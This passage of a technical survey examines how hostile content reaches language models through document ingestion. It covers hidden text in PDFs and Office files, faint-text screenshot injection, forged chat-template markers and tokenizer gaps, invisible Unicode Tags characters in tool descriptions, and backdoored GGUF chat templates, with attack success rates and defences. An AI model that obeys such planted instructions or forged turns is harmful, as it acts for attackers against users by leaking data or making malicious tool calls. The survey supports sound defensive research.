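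*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector for hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages. The detector found the prompt in all 26 test documents, 16 of them PDFs, across a range of hiding methods that included malicious fonts. Its developer made these documents synthetically, and 26 are too few to estimate how often the detector would miss an attack.

Liu and Ming wrote a static scanner, which inspects a PDF's structure without drawing the page. It looks for features that could make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text, text that the viewer will not draw and fonts without a mapping table. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper on average. It flagged all 25 of the original test files, but Liu and Ming had written its rules for those files, so the result is little evidence of how many new attacks it would detect.

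False alarms were measured on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 papers from security and AI conferences. A finding is high-confidence when the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap.

| Family | Papers: any finding | Papers: high confidence | Web PDFs: any finding | Web PDFs: high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.46% | 0.46% |
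| Hidden text | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.48% | 0.28% |
| Reading order | 3.08% | 0.00% | 1.53% | 0.00% |
| Font decoding | 6.81% | 6.81% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

The scanner flags few enough files for semantic overrides and hidden text that someone could check each one. The rate is much higher for font decoding, where it gave a high-confidence warning for about 320 of the 4,722 papers. All 30 that the researchers inspected were harmless. LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, often produces fonts without a mapping table. A conference that blocked every flagged PDF would reject papers from many honest authors.

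These rates are also accurate only if the collections contain no real attacks. They probably contain few or none, but only about five papers had hidden-text findings, and Lin found that some AI researchers have hidden text in their work.

The scanner flagged five of seven samples from a separate toolkit for hiding prompts in PDFs. The two it missed used metadata and invisible Unicode characters, which Liu and Ming had not set out to cover. The committee that accepted their paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that the scanner's fixed rules can't be adjusted to trade missed attacks against false alarms, and that a flagged PDF may be safe to give to a model. Liu and Ming recommend the scanner only for choosing which files need a closer look.

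One proposed long-term solution is for products to compare the rendered page with the extracted text, decide which differences are legitimate and block the rest. Repairing individual extractors would not be enough, because a new one could follow the standard and reintroduce the same gaps. The difficult part is deciding which differences are legitimate, because replacement text that describes a symbol for a blind reader, for example, is supposed to differ from what the page shows.

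### The same problem in Office files

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files create similar mismatches. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) studied ten extractors for these formats. It found 19 places in the files where at least one extractor returned content that people could not see, and 12 where at least one dropped content that people could see.

Some mismatches involve no hidden content. Excel can display figures in thousands, so a cell that stores 1,000,000 appears as $1,000. Several popular extractors return the stored number, so a manager might approve a budget of $1,000 while an assistant reports $1,000,000. PowerPoint also has a reading-order problem, because its file format does not specify an order for the text boxes on a slide.

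Li built five attacks from such differences and tried them on four chat assistants and four coding agents. None of the attacks contained an instruction. An attack counted as successful if the response used the attacker's version without noting a discrepancy. Every product was vulnerable to at least one attack, and Gemini was vulnerable to all five. The number-format attack succeeded in at least nine out of ten trials on every assistant and on three of the four coding agents.

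Li's defence, Prism, works out from the file what text an Office application would display and passes only that text to the model. It leaves out what the application would hide and applies number formats, which takes about half a millisecond per document. If the specification does not determine what a person would see, Prism renders the document with several programs and compares their output.

This approach suits Office files because most of the relevant display rules are explicit in the markup. A PDF scanner can also detect text that is transparent or outside the page. But the letter a person sees in a PDF depends on the glyph's shape, and a program can identify that letter only by drawing the glyph and recognising it.

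## Optical character recognition and page rendering

Render-based ingestion turns each page into an image and reads that image instead of the text layer, the machine-readable text stored in a PDF. A product can run optical character recognition (OCR) on the image and give the language model the transcript, or give the image itself to a model that accepts pictures. Both designs keep text that exists only in the text layer from reaching the model, but they have different weaknesses.

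### From page image to characters

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes the stages of OCR and studies Tesseract, a widely used open-source program. The table shows which stages of a program like Tesseract are fixed code and which rely on training.

| Stage | What it does | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast thresholding (some programs) | Makes every pixel black or white | Fixed |
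| Layout analysis | Finds blocks of text, straightens them and cuts them into lines | Fixed |
| Scaling | Adjusts each line to the size and brightness the recogniser expects | Fixed |
| Recognition | Estimates which characters the line contains | Learned |
| Decoding | Picks the most probable text | Fixed, but uses the learned estimates |

The thresholding method can determine whether faint text survives. A single cut-off for the whole page may turn pale grey letters white, while a cut-off that adapts to the brightness of each area may turn the same letters solid black.

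Older recognisers worked on one character at a time, so a bad cut between characters could ruin the result. Since version 4, Tesseract has used a neural network that reads a whole line. At each position along the line, the network gives a probability to every character and to a "blank". The program then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so that c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Many sequences reduce to the same word, so the probability of a text t, given a line image x, is a sum over all of them:

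p(t | x) = Σ<sub>a</sub> Π<sub>i</sub> p(a<sub>i</sub> | x),

where a is any sequence that reduces to t and a<sub>i</sub> is its character at position i. With vision-language models, which have no separate stages, it is harder to trace the cause of a mistake.

### What rendering removes

Rendering avoids most of the extraction gaps described in the previous section. An OCR program does not use false mapping tables or replacement text, and it cannot read text that the renderer does not draw. It works from the shapes of the letters, so missing font information does not matter. The order of text in the file does not matter either, but layout analysis has to work out the reading order and may get it wrong. Liu and Ming consider rendering the strongest defence against attacks on the text layer, provided that a product uses it consistently.

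The product also has to discard the text layer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's services send both page images and extracted text to a model, and their APIs still exposed most of the gaps.

Rendering can also introduce a new parser differential, between the user's PDF viewer and the service's renderer. While searching for extraction gaps, Liu and Ming found 82 groups of test files that rendered differently across programs but produced no difference in the extracted text. They set these aside because they were looking for text differences. A service that relies on rendering would need to know whether any of these rendering differences could change the words that appear on a page.

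### Long documents and the cost of rendering

Gemini's web chat had exposed none of the gaps in one-page documents, so Liu and Ming tested it on longer ones. They added harmless filler pages and kept the altered page at the end. The service exposed none of the 25 gaps at 40 and 80 pages, but it exposed 21 at 120 pages. These were all 14 gaps in the semantic override and hidden-text families, six of the eight font-decoding gaps and one of the three reading-order gaps.

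Liu and Ming infer from this behaviour that the service switches from page images to text extraction somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. They could not observe the switch directly, and the service gave users no sign of it. The altered page always came last, so they also could not tell whether the service extracted text from the whole document or only from its later pages. Either way, someone who tested the service with short files would have concluded that it was safe from these gaps.

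Processing time is a likely reason for such a switch, since rendering takes longer with every added page. Liu and Ming timed two ways of checking 4,722 academic papers on the same desktop computer. Their static scanner averaged under 0.3 seconds per paper, or under 24 minutes for the whole collection. Rendering the pages and running Tesseract on them averaged over 20 seconds per paper, or over 26 hours in all.

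The scanner only flags suspicious files, while OCR produces text that a model can use. A service could combine the two by rendering only the flagged files. The scanner flagged at most about 10% of these papers, so rendering those would take roughly 2.6 hours at 20 seconds each. However, any file the scanner missed would go to the model with its text layer intact.

### Text that people can barely see

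When a program renders a page as an image, text in exactly the same colour as its background disappears, but text in a slightly different colour remains. A program can measure a difference in brightness that a person overlooks.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a report by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, demonstrates a prompt injection attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask its assistant about it. The researchers put faint instructions in an image on a page, and when a user took a screenshot, the assistant treated the instructions as commands. The researchers suspect that Comet used OCR to extract the text, but could not confirm this because the browser is not open source. According to the report, Comet passed the extracted text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. The researchers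 reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. They give no success rate for the attack.

Hiding text from people can also make it hard for the machine to read. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested several ways of blending instructions into photographs. The one that people could not perceive was the least effective, because the model often failed to detect the text. The range of contrast in which an attack works therefore depends on the person's eyesight and screen as well as on the recogniser.

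Previewing the image can expose an image-scaling attack, but it is much less useful against faint text because the user would see the same faint letters. Previewing the OCR transcript would reveal the text. Software can also search for it. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for web agents that work from screenshots, reverses light and dark before running OCR to make low-contrast text easier to extract, then looks for wording that suggests an attack.

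### Attacks on the recogniser

An attacker can also make the recogniser misread visible text. In 2018, Song and Shmatikov made small changes to the pixels of printed words so that Tesseract read a word as its opposite while people still read the original. They tested 120 pairs of similar-looking opposites, such as "ascend" and "descend", in 16 typefaces and styles. Tesseract returned the opposite word for 79% to 97% of the pairs, depending on the typeface, and the rate was above 90% for most typefaces.

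Small changes to an image could alter the meaning of a whole document. In one email, Tesseract misread a date, a name and a request for five minutes of someone's time, which became 50 minutes. In another, a statement that the United States would increase its forces in Afghanistan came out as a decrease. The altered text was still grammatical, so spelling and grammar checks would not have caught it. Programs that relied on the transcript also failed. A sentiment classifier for film reviews fell from 100% to 5% accuracy on a set of reviews it had previously classified correctly.

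The attack required full knowledge of Tesseract's network and the steps before it, and the altered images did not work on other OCR programs. OCRopus, for example, also used a neural network, but its fixed thresholding code incidentally protected that network by reducing every pixel to black or white, which removed almost all of the changes. An altered word also had to be made again for each document, because the network's reading of a word depended on the words around it. To survive printing and scanning, the changes usually had to be so large that Tesseract rejected the image as too noisy, although one printed example succeeded.

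### Errors without an attacker

OCR can misrepresent a document that nobody has tampered with. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) tested ten OCR systems on 570 business and historical documents, most of them chosen for features that make OCR difficult, such as watermarks, multiple columns and tables that continue across pages. The best system, PaddleOCR-VL, scored 92.9% on an established benchmark and 78.2% on these documents. PP-StructureV3 fell from 86.7% to 60.3%. Layout caused some of the most extreme failures. On old books with vertical text, one system scored 0.1% and another 87.1%.

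When the transcripts were used in a retrieval system to answer questions, errors in individual characters often did little harm. Across the ten systems, OCR accuracy on watermarked documents averaged 80.5%, but the answers were 90.2% accurate, because the surrounding text let the model work out what was missing. Lost formatting did much more damage. For documents in which colour, underlining or strikethrough carried meaning, OCR accuracy was 82.9% and answer accuracy only about 53%. The questions for these documents asked specifically about the formatting, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary questions.

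In one example, a contract's delivery deadline was changed from 90 days to 60, with the old figure struck out. The OCR program read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, so the extracted clause contained both numbers. The model could not identify the deadline and attributed this to "drafting errors" in the contract. The usual measures of OCR quality count wrong characters or words, so they would have recorded no mistake.

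Giving the model page images does not reliably solve this. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 the retrieved pages as images instead of text, its accuracy on the formatted documents rose from 40% to 52%, but its average accuracy across all documents fell from 74% to 53%.

Models can also miss text that people read easily in the same image. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were considerably less accurate on text rendered in very small type or brush-style lettering than on the same text supplied as characters. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) altered Chinese and English words in ways that left them legible to people but sharply reduced the accuracy of leading models. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), ten people could read both overlapping layers of text in 96% of 300 images, while models read only one layer.

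### Transcript or page image

Rendering does not remove an instruction visible on the page, but the form in which the model receives that instruction can affect whether it complies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, asked models ordinary questions about documents containing planted instructions to add a marker to the answer or put it in a particular format. An attack succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction. With one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was 71% when the document arrived as its original text, 42% as an OCR transcript and 1% as page images.

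The model could often read the instructions in the images, and it copied them out correctly for about 70% of the pages when asked. Giving the model an OCR transcript therefore protects against a false text layer but loses much of the resistance that this model showed to instructions in pictures. If Comet did use OCR, as Chaikin and Sahib suspect, it may have been more likely to follow the faint instructions than if it had used the screenshot alone.

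In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) propose using this difference as a defence by turning all untrusted text into images before an agent's model receives it. They tested ten models with seven fixed attacks and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked. In tests with uploaded documents, where an attack worked if the model called the attacker's chosen tool, the share of compromised tasks fell from 75% to 0% for GPT-5.4 mini. In a separate test, where an attack worked only if the agent completed the attacker's goal, the share fell from 83% to 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

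In both studies, the protection varied between models and attacks. Qwen3-VL-8B still followed 78% of the image instructions that told it to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. When Zhang and colleagues pooled attacks from automated tools and paid experts, rendering reduced the success rate from 98% to 10% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 98% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive attack that used images to obtain malicious tool calls from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at least 47% of the time.

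The defence also has practical drawbacks. Rendering every tool result as an image left one model's success at fixing software bugs unchanged but lowered that of two others by 9 and 10 percentage points, since a single misread character can invalidate a code edit. A long result rendered as one tall image could become unreadable after downscaling, but splitting it into pages largely fixed this. The defence does not protect against attacks in scanned PDFs and screenshots, because the attacker's text in them is already an image.

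Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between text and images to training, since models learn to follow instructions mostly from text. They tested this by training three open models on harmless instructions presented as images. Attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks. Developers who train agents to work from screenshots could unintentionally make them more vulnerable in the same way.

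## Tokenizers and chat templates

Text from a document, whether it comes from a text layer or an OCR transcript, passes through the chat template and the tokenizer before it reaches the model. If text in the supplier's report can produce the same markers as the template, the model may treat part of the report as a message from someone else.

### From separate messages to one sequence

The chat template writes each message as an opening marker, a role name (such as system, user, assistant or tool), the message text and a closing marker. Some templates also have markers for tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning.

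The tokenizer usually works in two steps, as Yang, Jang and Lim explain in *Nameless Tokenization* (2026). It first searches the text for strings listed in a table, which gives each string its own number. A subword model then breaks the remaining text into common words and fragments. The template's markers are in the table, so the tokenizer gives them their reserved numbers wherever they occur, including inside a message.

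Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen3, a family of downloadable models from Alibaba. Qwen3 opens each turn with a twelve-character marker, which a tokenizer can encode as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same text. If the supplier's report contains the marker and the tokenizer returns the reserved token, the model receives the same token number that it gets at a real turn boundary. The researchers confirmed that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, encoded markers as reserved tokens in both user messages and tool results.

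SQL injection works in a similar way. A website might look up a customer by pasting a name between quotation marks in a database query. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database may end the name there and run the rest as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database treats every character in the name as data. A chat template can keep the same separation by using token numbers that only the template can produce. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* describes this as the standard design, but the tokenizers that come with downloadable models do not enforce it by default.

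### An audit of 256 tokenizers

Yang and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let C be the set of reserved numbers that a template uses, and let E(t) be the numbers that the tokenizer produces from a text t. An attacker cannot forge a marker if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅

for every text t that the attacker might supply. Standard software breaks this rule with the simplest possible text, the marker itself, because the same function encodes both the template and the messages.

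Of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public site, the researchers tested the 256 that had a usable tokenizer, a chat template and at least one suitable marker. In all 256, some text in a user message could produce a reserved token. The usual advice is to turn on an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still failed with it on. The option covers only tokens that the model's publisher has labelled as special, and many publishers do not label the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

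The option protected every Meta, Google and OpenAI tokenizer in the sample, but left 84.7% of Qwen's and 72.2% of DeepSeek's open to forgery. Agents read untrusted content mainly through tool results, so the most exposed part of the prompt may be unprotected even with the option on.

Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in a separate survey of 400 popular chat models, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations between them. The option missed tool or reasoning markers in 33 of these configurations, which cover 255 of the models.

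Both studies concern self-hosted models. A hosted service can refuse text that contains a reserved marker, and outsiders usually cannot inspect its tokenizer.

### A tokenizer that cannot produce the markers from text

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called *nameless tokenization*, which encodes the template and the messages separately. Messages go through a copy of the tokenizer whose table of special strings is empty, so the reserved numbers still exist but no string maps to them. For the template, the software puts a placeholder where each message belongs, finds the markers that come from the template itself and inserts their numbers directly. All remaining text goes through the same copy of the tokenizer.

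Nameless tokenization guarantees that no message text can produce a reserved token, so developers don't need a list of forbidden spellings. Yang and colleagues tested this with 16,415 variations on the markers, including changes of case, added spaces and alternative Unicode forms. Without a defence, 27.3% of the variations produced a reserved token. The usual option reduced this to 5.1%, and nameless tokenization reduced it to zero.

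One condition is that the ordinary vocabulary does not contain the reserved numbers. Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and found an exception in Kimi-K2, where the subword model could produce five tool markers without using the table. They had to block those five explicitly. They also warn against calling the subword model directly as a shortcut. This seems to work on the markers a developer would probably test, but it drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji.

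Filters that delete markers from messages can also prevent forgery, but they damage text that legitimately contains markers, such as log files. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or redact markers in 200 blocks of text. Average accuracy was 8.5% with a standard tokenizer, 2.2% with a filter that deleted markers and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. Yang and colleagues did not estimate how often such text occurs in real use. On ordinary prompts, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method.

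### What the guarantee leaves open

Preventing forged tokens did much less to stop attacks. Yang and colleagues gave five models simple tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and added to the text an instruction to output a fixed string. An attack succeeded if the string appeared in the answer. They kept the instruction the same and changed the markers in front of it.

| Markers before the instruction | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
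|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled turn markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |

Text that resembled a turn boundary was usually enough to forge a user turn, even without the reserved tokens. Misspelled markers, which never produced those tokens, worked 93% of the time. One model, Ministral-3-8B, accounted for almost all of the fall in the success rate from 99.9% to 92.8%. With a differently worded instruction, the defence made almost no difference to the average success rate.

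The drop in attack success for forged tool results also came from one model. Only two of the five models, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral-3-8B, had a chat template with a tool role. The defence cut the success rate from 66.2% to 14.5% on Qwen3.8-27B, but the rate on Ministral-3-8B was close to zero with or without it.

Forged system turns succeeded more often on three models, even though the defence worked as designed and the text produced no reserved tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. This model usually ignored the attacker's instruction when reserved tokens put it in a separate system turn, but without those tokens the instruction stays in the user's message, which the model is about to answer.

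Nameless tokenization helped more when the developer also included a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that sentence alone reduced the success rate of injected instructions without markers to 4.1%, but forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged turns to 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral-3-8B. The sentence alone stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B. It had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, where forged turns succeeded about as often with nameless tokenization as without it.

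Deleting the markers sometimes worked better because it removed their text as well as their token IDs. With a bare task instruction, deletion lowered the success rate of forged user turns to 74.6%, compared with 92.8% for nameless tokenization. This protection may be worth the damage to the text in a product whose users never need to discuss template markers.

### The same text with different tokens

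Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of the reserved token more directly, by changing only how the tokenizer encoded the attacker's text. They put the forged markers in a tool result and counted the attack as successful if the model called the attacker's tool.

Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which could affect the model's behaviour. The researchers therefore compared three versions of each prompt:

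- **Reserved** encodes each forged marker as its reserved token.
- **Split** encodes the markers as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched** keeps the reserved tokens but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt is exactly as long as Split.

They define the value of the reserved token as

Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split),

where ASR is the attack success rate. The table shows the results for 400 cases of each type. In "harm" cases the injected instruction asked for a harmful action, and in "theft" cases it asked for the user's data.

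| Model | Case type | Reserved | Matched | Split | Δ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Theft | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harm | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Theft | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harm | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Theft | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 |
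| Qwen3-8B | Harm | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Theft | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 |

Reserved and Matched never differed by more than 1.7 points, so the extra tokens had little effect. On three of the four families, the reserved tokens accounted for most of the attack's success. On Qwen3-8B, the wording of the markers mattered more, and capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points.

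Qwen3-8B normally reasons in writing before it acts, and it apparently used this reasoning to interpret the split markers as a new turn. The reserved token's advantage in the harm cases rose from 8 points to 50 when reasoning was turned off.

These results conflict with an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, who also split the markers on Qwen3-8B. The probability of the attacker's tool call barely changed, falling from 100.00% to 99.99%, and they concluded that reserved tokens were not important. When Zhan and colleagues split the markers in the same way, one token per character, the attack's success rate fell by 54 percentage points. When Zhan and colleagues instead measured the probability of the call, as Deng and colleagues had, it barely changed on Qwen3-8B but fell by 40 points on Llama-3.1.

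The difference comes from how Deng and colleagues measured. They looked only at cases where the attack already worked, and calculated the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool when it was about to name one. On Qwen3-8B that probability was so close to 100% that it could hardly show an effect. The measurement also could not show whether splitting the markers made the model less likely to reach the point of naming a tool.

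The two September 2026 studies also seem to conflict on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the reserved tokens reduced the attack's success by 50 to 58 points in Zhan and colleagues' study, but by only 0.3 points in Yang and colleagues' study. The difference is probably due to where the attacker's text appeared. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, which the model had to treat as a new message before acting on it. Yang and colleagues put it in the user's message, which the model would normally follow anyway, and asked only for a string. When they told the model to treat the user's message as data, removing the reserved tokens reduced the attack's success by 48 points.

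In complete agent tasks, where the attacker's goal took several steps, the effect was smaller, at 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. Zhan and colleagues also tested attacks built only from the tool markers that the usual option misses. The reserved tokens made a difference of 9 to 20 points in these attacks, so the gap in the option matters in practice.

### Training determines what a marker is worth

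A document can produce a reserved token only if the tokenizer allows it, and the model's response to that token depends on its training. None of the three base models that Zhan and colleagues tested favoured the reserved marker over the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens. The preference came from instruction tuning, in which a model can learn to treat the marker as the start of a new instruction.

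Training can also make a model treat other tokens much like reserved ones. Zhan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew that the tokenizer blocked reserved tokens and searched for substitutes. In the harm cases, the best substitutes came within 2 to 12 points of the original attack's success rate. On three of the four models, these were ordinary tokens that the model represents internally much like the reserved ones.

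Training can make forged markers almost ineffective. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with ASIDE, a method that makes a model represent instructions and data differently. Forged system turns never succeeded against this model, even with a standard tokenizer, but succeeded 98% of the time against a version without such training. However, the ASIDE model was 11.4 points less accurate on ordinary tasks.

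### How models work out who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how a model represents the source of a message. They put the same passages of web text inside the markers for different roles and trained a simple classifier, called a *role probe*, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect.

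The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, it gave the model's written reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as a user message. The style of the text had the same effect inside the model as the marker, and outweighed the marker when the two conflicted. The probe's results also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least role confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

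This is compatible with the large effect of reserved tokens in the fixed-text experiment. Ye and colleagues changed the markers around text that already had a strong style, while Zhan and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the tokens. A model can use both style and markers to identify the speaker.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* found that models differ in how easily misleading text and fake markers fool them. The researchers inserted these into conversations and asked models who had sent a particular passage. Misleading text rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading text than to fake markers alone.

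Attacks that combined the two worked on every leading commercial model in the study, even though the models received the fake markers as ordinary tokens. GPT-5.4 carried out malicious tasks 47.8% of the time when they appeared in a tool result and 49.8% of the time when the user asked for them directly. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 29.7% and 28.6%. Both models refused many of the tasks regardless of the source, but forged requests worked about as often as real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 followed forged requests less often than real ones, with rates of 22.0% and 34.8%. The test let the attacker insert any text into a tool result, which some products would prevent by filtering or altering certain characters.

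Training against one form of the attack gave little protection against the other. Qwen3.5-27B remained vulnerable to fake markers in Qwen's own format after it was trained to ignore misleading text. Training it against fake markers gave no protection against misleading text.

Detection was more successful. The software that runs the model always has a record of which messages came from tools, so it can flag a tool result when a role probe shows that the model is treating part of it as a user's message. Probes trained on conversations made of random tokens separated clean inputs from successful attacks almost perfectly, even for types of attack not used in training. This method cannot detect an instruction that the model follows while correctly treating it as tool output.

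### Invisible characters

Many Unicode characters are invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of them. Some of the 130 may be visible in other programs.

Unicode's Tags block contains an invisible counterpart for every printable ASCII character. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that security researchers have known since 2024 that several leading models can read text written in these characters and follow instructions in it. Hiding text this way is often called *ASCII smuggling*. It works because the font draws nothing for these characters, but the tokenizer still produces tokens for them.

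A user can approve a tool without seeing everything the model will read. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool's description appears in an approval dialog and then goes into the model's input on every turn, but the protocol does not require the two versions to match. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight ways of planting instructions in tool descriptions and related fields. All eight delivered the instruction to the model's input, and four got past a filter that searched for suspicious wording. Only the version written in Unicode Tags characters both passed the filter and left nothing visible in the approval view. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries. The tests did not measure how often a model would obey the instructions.

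*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models act on invisible text. Each of 30 trivia questions had a visible correct answer and an invisible instruction to give a different one. Without tools or hints about the hidden text, the models followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running code but no hints, they followed it in 0% to 11% of cases. The most susceptible models followed it in 98% to 100% of cases when they had both the tool and an explanation of the encoding, because they could write a program to decode the text.

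An attacker who controls only a document or email usually cannot add such an explanation to the system message, so the highest figures measure what the models can decode rather than how often an ordinary attack would succeed. Results also differed by developer. In the tests with hints and tools, GPT-5.2 decoded a scheme based on zero-width characters about 70% of the time but almost never decoded Tags characters, while Claude Opus 4 decoded Tags characters every time. Graves suggests that differences in tokenizers or training data may be responsible.

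Chat products may remove these characters before the model receives them. Cyber Security News reports tests by the security firm FireTail in which ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove Tags characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. Graves sent text to Claude models through the API, where the characters evidently survived, so developers who build on an API may not get the chat product's filter.

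### Who should fix invisible text

Vendors disagree about who is responsible for invisible-text attacks. Microsoft changed Copilot in 2024 after a researcher showed that invisible text could help an attacker steal data, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024). FireTail reported its findings to Google on 18 September 2025, but Google dismissed the technique as social engineering and told the firm it would take no action. Google holds users responsible, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*.

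Google's description fits the final step of some attacks, in which a user believes a false summary, but it fits the earlier steps poorly. In an example from vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the title of a calendar event appears to be just "Meeting", but Gemini also reads characters that the calendar does not display. A careful user would find nothing wrong with the invitation, whereas Google could compare the displayed text with the text it gives the model.

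Removing every invisible character would damage some legitimate text. Graves notes that some Indic scripts need zero-width characters to display correctly and that many emoji use them to join several characters. He recommends removing the Tags block and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters instead of whole categories of characters. Rashidi proposes that approval dialogs show exactly what the model will receive, which would reveal hidden text without deleting it.

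*Unicode normalisation*, which converts equivalent characters to a standard form, is a separate process. Some forms of it turn the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary Latin letters. If normalisation happens after a security check, characters that passed the filter may become a marker, so the filter needs to examine the text in its final form. Normalisation doesn't remove characters from the Tags block, because they have no visible equivalent to convert to.

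### Altered templates in downloaded models

The attacks described so far imitate a genuine template, but an attacker can also change the template itself. Many people who run models on their own computers download them as GGUF files, which combine a model's trained weights with its tokenizer settings and chat template. Volunteers make many of these files from models that companies published in other formats. The template is a small program that runs on every request, and it can contain conditional logic as well as formatting.

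Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested templates that added a hidden instruction to the system message when the user's request contained a particular phrase. They did not change the models' weights. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and barely changed when it was absent. The attack worked in all four programs they used to run the models.

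Models that follow instructions well can be more vulnerable to this attack. Among Llama models, the smallest had 19.2% accuracy with the phrase present, and the largest had 0.2%. The attack was less effective on Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly.

Defences against prompt injection offered little protection. In one test with agents, Fogel and colleagues used delimiters to mark tool results as untrusted, but this did not measurably reduce the attack's success. The hidden instruction was in the system message, so the model received it as if the developer had written it.

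Fogel and colleagues uploaded files with altered chat templates to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and its security scans raised no warning. These scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, while the altered templates used only ordinary template commands. Hugging Face replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio's developer said users were responsible for reviewing the models they download. The researchers removed the files after the test.

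There is no evidence that anyone has used this method in a real attack. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson examined data from about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face and found no malicious templates. He calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". His analysis reduced the data to about 50 distinct templates worth inspecting, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 in April 2026. The site had grown by then and the two studies may have grouped templates differently, but the gap is large enough that Hodgkinson's method could have missed an unusual template.

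Developers can find an added condition by comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's original publisher released. Someone has to review the differences, because many organisations change templates for legitimate reasons. Pillar Security warns that a model's web page can display a clean template while the download contains an altered one, so the comparison must use the template inside the file itself.

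## How retrieved passages are cut, cleaned and placed in a prompt

Between text extraction and the chat template, a retrieval system removes markup, splits the text into passages, ranks and labels them, and inserts the highest-ranked ones into the prompt. Each step keeps most of the words but can lose information about them, such as who wrote a sentence, whether it was visible on the page and where a quotation ended. The model may need that information to judge how far to trust the text.

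### From a web page to a prompt

Suppose the email assistant also searches saved web pages, including the supplier's page about a pump. The page contains the supplier's description, a safety notice quoted from a regulator, customer reviews and another company's advertisement.

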